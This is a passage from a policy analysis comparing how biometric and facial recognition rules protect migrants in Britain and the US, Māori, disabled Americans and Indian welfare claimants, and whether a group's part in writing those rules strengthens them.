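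Ministers can argue that immigration rules mean little if nobody enforces them, and that a camera is less likely than an officer to pick people out by skin colour. The second argument depends on who is on the watchlist. A list of overstayers contains only foreign nationals, and the people the software wrongly matches will tend to resemble them. Many will be British people of the same ethnic background, who may have to prove their status to an officer, something white British passers-by will seldom have to do.

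Parliament has not voted on immigration officers' use of live facial recognition. According to the Home Office's *IE LFR Legal Mandate*, officers rely on "implied powers" in the Immigration Act 1971. The government's promised law may not fill the gap. The Home Office announcement of 4 November describes rules for the police and does not mention immigration. The Home Office accepted that the law should also cover other law enforcement bodies, but the immigration service processes its administrative cases under general data protection rules rather than law enforcement ones. If the new law follows that division, police using a camera to find a burglar would need to meet stricter conditions than immigration officers using one to find an overstayer. Jake Hurfurt of Big Brother Watch called the move from suspected criminals to administrative cases a difference in kind.

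The Home Office published its immigration policy on 8 October, and the Guardian and Liberty reported on the plans the day they were announced. Harkness found that the relevant documents had disappeared from the government's website a day later, though the department may only have been replacing them. Officers have also tested cameras in Manchester, according to an LBC report cited in Crow's Nest's *UK Home Office deployed live facial…* (2026).

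Migrants' groups have had more success in court than in consultations. The3million and Open Rights Group challenged an exemption that let the Home Office withhold people's own data from them in immigration cases. Judges ruled the exemption unlawful in 2021 and its rewritten version unlawful in 2023. The exemption remains, with more safeguards. Access to this data matters because the3million's main fear is wrong records, and people cannot correct an entry they have not seen.

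### A match on an agent's phone

In the United States, immigration agents can scan people's faces with a phone app called Mobile Fortify, which was reported in June 2025. The app searches government databases that hold more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). According to the government's own privacy document, quoted in Reason's *Don't want ICE to scan your face* (2025), Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) gives people no opportunity to decline, and agents might photograph citizens.

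Representative Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, says ICE officials described a facial recognition match as a "definitive determination" of someone's status, even over a birth certificate. Tech Policy Press' *ICE's reckless reliance on facial recognition puts us all in danger* contrasts this with the police in New York and Miami, who treat a match as a lead, not grounds for arrest. If Thompson's account is right, the practice is dangerous because the database is so large. If the software made one false match in a billion comparisons, someone with no photograph among 1.2 billion images would have about a 70% chance of matching somebody. Agents may search a smaller set, and a strict threshold would lower the false match rate, but a birth certificate is better evidence than a match from a search on that scale.

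The app also affects people who are not migrants. ICE drew up plans to give it to more than 1,000 local police agencies, according to Biometric Update's *ICE plans to give local police facial recognition app for immigration enforcement*. Michigan Public's *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (2026) reports that some agencies had it by June 2026, and that the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, had acknowledged that the department used facial recognition on protesters. A group of senators had asked ICE to stop using the app in autumn 2025, but their request was not binding.

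Protection at the US border depends partly on citizenship. A rule that took effect in December 2025 lets border officers photograph every non-citizen who leaves the country, including children under 14 and people over 79, who had been exempt, according to Reuters' *US expands facial recognition at borders to track non-citizens* (2025). Citizens can opt out of being photographed (Alms, 2025). The federal Privacy Act of 1974, which lets people see and correct government records about themselves, covers only citizens and permanent residents.

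### What New Zealand asks organisations to consider

New Zealand requires businesses and public agencies to take into account the cultural impacts and effects on Māori, the country's Indigenous people, when they assess whether to collect biometric data. Before collecting it, they must also show that the system is effective and necessary, and that the benefits outweigh the privacy risks. These rules are in the Privacy Commissioner's Biometric Processing Privacy Code, which took effect in November 2025. Organisations that already used biometrics had until August 2026 to comply.

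The code also restricts the use of biometrics to infer emotions, ethnicity or sex, so on paper it does more to limit automated gender recognition than the EU's ban does.

Many Māori regard the head as *tapu*, or sacred. A *moko*, a traditional facial tattoo, can record a person's ancestry, so a face scan may hold information about a family as well as an individual. Indigenous data sovereignty is the idea that Indigenous peoples should govern data about themselves, both collectively and individually. Te Mana Raraunga, a Māori network, argues that Māori should govern Māori data. Te Hiku's speakers could govern their language recordings because they held the recordings themselves.

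The code stops well short of this. The Commissioner consulted Māori before issuing it, but organisations only have to consider effects on Māori, not seek their agreement. A supermarket could write a careful assessment, conclude that preventing shoplifting matters more, and switch on its cameras. If it neglects the duty, an individual can complain to the Commissioner and then go to a tribunal, but a tribe, or *iwi*, cannot veto the cameras.

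The Commissioner investigated a trial of face-scanning cameras in 25 North Island supermarkets. The cameras scanned faces about 226 million times, including repeat visits, and raised 1,742 alerts, of which staff confirmed 1,208. The supermarkets' evaluation estimated that serious harmful behaviour fell by 16%. In Rotorua, staff wrongly took Te Ani Solomon, a Māori woman, for a banned customer. The Commissioner found the trial lawful under the earlier rules but wanted improvements before any wider use. A Māori veto might have spared Solomon, but some of the shop workers whom the cameras protect are also Māori, so a tribal authority would have had to choose between protecting them and protecting shoppers like her.

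### A second way in for disabled people

Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act requires American federal agencies to buy technology that disabled people can use. Under its standards, from 2000, any system that identified people by their bodies had to offer an alternative that did not require the user to have a particular bodily feature. The US Access Board writes these standards, and by law most of its 13 public members must be disabled. Disabled people therefore vote on the rules, whereas a consultation would only let them comment.

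Even so, the Board loosened the rule in 2017. An agency may now rely on biometrics alone if it offers two kinds, such as a face scan and a fingerprint. The second option helps people who cannot use the first, but people who can use neither are shut out.

Section 508 binds only the federal government. The Americans with Disabilities Act covers private businesses and requires reasonable changes, but does not mention biometrics. Britain's Equality Act imposes a similar duty on service providers, which includes planning for disabled customers in advance. In both countries, the disabled person usually has to complain or sue, often while still locked out of an account.

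India's Supreme Court went further in April 2025, when it held that the constitutional right to life includes digital access. Pragya Prasun, who survived an acid attack, had been unable to open a bank account because the identity check required customers to blink. Regulators had approved the checks without considering people who could not blink. After Prasun and Amar Jain, a blind lawyer, brought legal challenges, the court ordered changes to online identity checks, including alternatives to blinking.

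### Aadhaar and the ration shop

Welfare claimants have the most to lose from India's Aadhaar identity system. About a billion people had enrolled by the time parliament passed the Aadhaar Act in 2016. The government classed it as a money bill, which the upper house cannot block. The Act lets authorities require Aadhaar identification for subsidised food, pensions and other benefits. At many ration shops, a member of the household puts a finger on a reader that checks the print against the central database. Manual work wears down fingerprints and age dries the skin, so the check tends to fail for the people who most need the grain.

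Estimates of how many people lose out differ widely because they count different things.

| Source | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| India's Economic Survey, 2016–17 | Failed authentications, by state | 49% in Jharkhand, 37% in Rajasthan, 6% in Gujarat |
| The authority's chief executive, 2018 | Failed authentications for government services | 12% |
| Dalberg's *State of Aadhaar*, 2019 | People excluded from a main welfare scheme for an Aadhaar-related reason | 0.8% |

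A failed attempt often succeeds on the second or third try, which explains much of the gap between the first two rows and the last. The last figure, 0.8%, is the best guide to lost benefits and comes from a survey of some 167,000 people. At the time, 0.8% of India's population was about ten million people. The same survey found that 27% of third-gender residents and 30% of homeless people had no Aadhaar number, compared with about 5% of adults overall.

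Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar tested fingerprint checks in Jharkhand's ration system in an experiment covering 15 million beneficiaries. The state introduced the checks earlier in areas the researchers chose at random. The checks alone did not reduce theft, and they cut the value of benefits by about 10% for households that had not previously linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card. When the state later used the transaction data to decide how much grain to send each shop, theft fell sharply, but so did the benefits that households received.

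In Dalberg's survey, nearly half of respondents had used Aadhaar to get a service for the first time, and more than nine in ten were satisfied with it. People without a birth certificate or other papers may find it easier to prove who they are with a fingerprint. Aadhaar works for most people, but their satisfaction is weak evidence about the households it doesn't work for.

In September 2018 India's Supreme Court upheld the use of Aadhaar for welfare by four votes to one, and ruled that companies could not use the Aadhaar Act to demand it. The majority also said that nobody entitled to a benefit should lose it because authentication failed. This is difficult to enforce, because a claimant whose fingerprint the machine rejects has to persuade the shopkeeper who controls the grain. In 2017 Santoshi Kumari, an 11-year-old girl in Jharkhand, died after her family lost its ration card because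 it wasn't linked to Aadhaar. Her mother said Santoshi had starved, while officials blamed malaria.

### Does a stronger voice bring stronger protection?

The table sets each group's main protection beside the part it played in writing the rule.

| Group and rule | Who can enforce it | Main exception | Part in writing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled Americans: an alternative to one biometric | The person affected, through a complaint or lawsuit | Private firms; two biometrics are enough | Seats and votes on the Access Board |
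| Māori: duty to consider effects | The Commissioner and a tribunal | No veto | Consulted |
| Queer people in the EU: ban on inferring sexual orientation | National regulators | Gender identity; some police uses | Campaigners lobbied, institutions decided |
| Migrants in Britain: Home Office policy | The data regulator and the courts | The department can rewrite the policy | None for the policy itself |
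| Indian welfare claimants: court ruling on failed authentication | The courts | Weak enforcement at the shop | None for the Act |

Groups with a formal role tend to have clearer rules. Disabled Americans had votes and got a specific requirement, while migrants had no say over the Home Office's policy and have little protection beyond the department's own promises. But five cases are too few to establish a general pattern, and judging which protection is stronger involves some guesswork, since a ban that a regulator never enforces may help less than a modest right to sue.

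Illinois is the clearest example of a law protecting people who had little part in making it. Legislators acted in 2008 partly because a fingerprint payment company had gone bankrupt and customers feared it would sell their data. Civil liberties lawyers worked on the bill, but queer people, migrants and sex workers were not its focus. They gained from a right that belonged to everyone and was worth enough money for lawyers to pursue. The trans refugee in Hungary had no part in writing data protection law either.

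Participation has also failed to protect people. The Budapest Pride march drew one of the largest crowds in Hungary for years, but the ban on Pride stayed in place until the government fell. In the EU, groups campaigned for bans on harmful AI in migration. The European Parliament voted to ban emotion recognition at borders, but the final law dropped that ban, and Greece got the border exception it wanted.

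The party in power explains some outcomes better than either voice or law. Hungary reversed its policy within months of Orbán's defeat, although Magyar had made no campaign promise about it, and American agencies became less willing to pursue biased algorithms after the change of president. Rights that depend on officials can disappear when the government changes. Courts change more slowly, but they also take time to act. The Court of Justice ruled on Hungary's 2021 law nearly five years after parliament passed it.

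Security fears, however, make legislators less willing to restrain a border force than a shop or a social network, and the exceptions in the AI Act cluster around policing, migration and national security. A trans woman seeking asylum therefore has stronger rights when an advertising screen scans her face than when a border officer does.

A group's voice and its legal protection may also both depend on immigration status. Citizens can vote, speak in public without risking deportation and stay in the country long enough to finish a court case. An overstayer whom a camera wrongly matches to someone with a deportation order may be unable to do any of these, and has a strong reason not to complain about the mistake.
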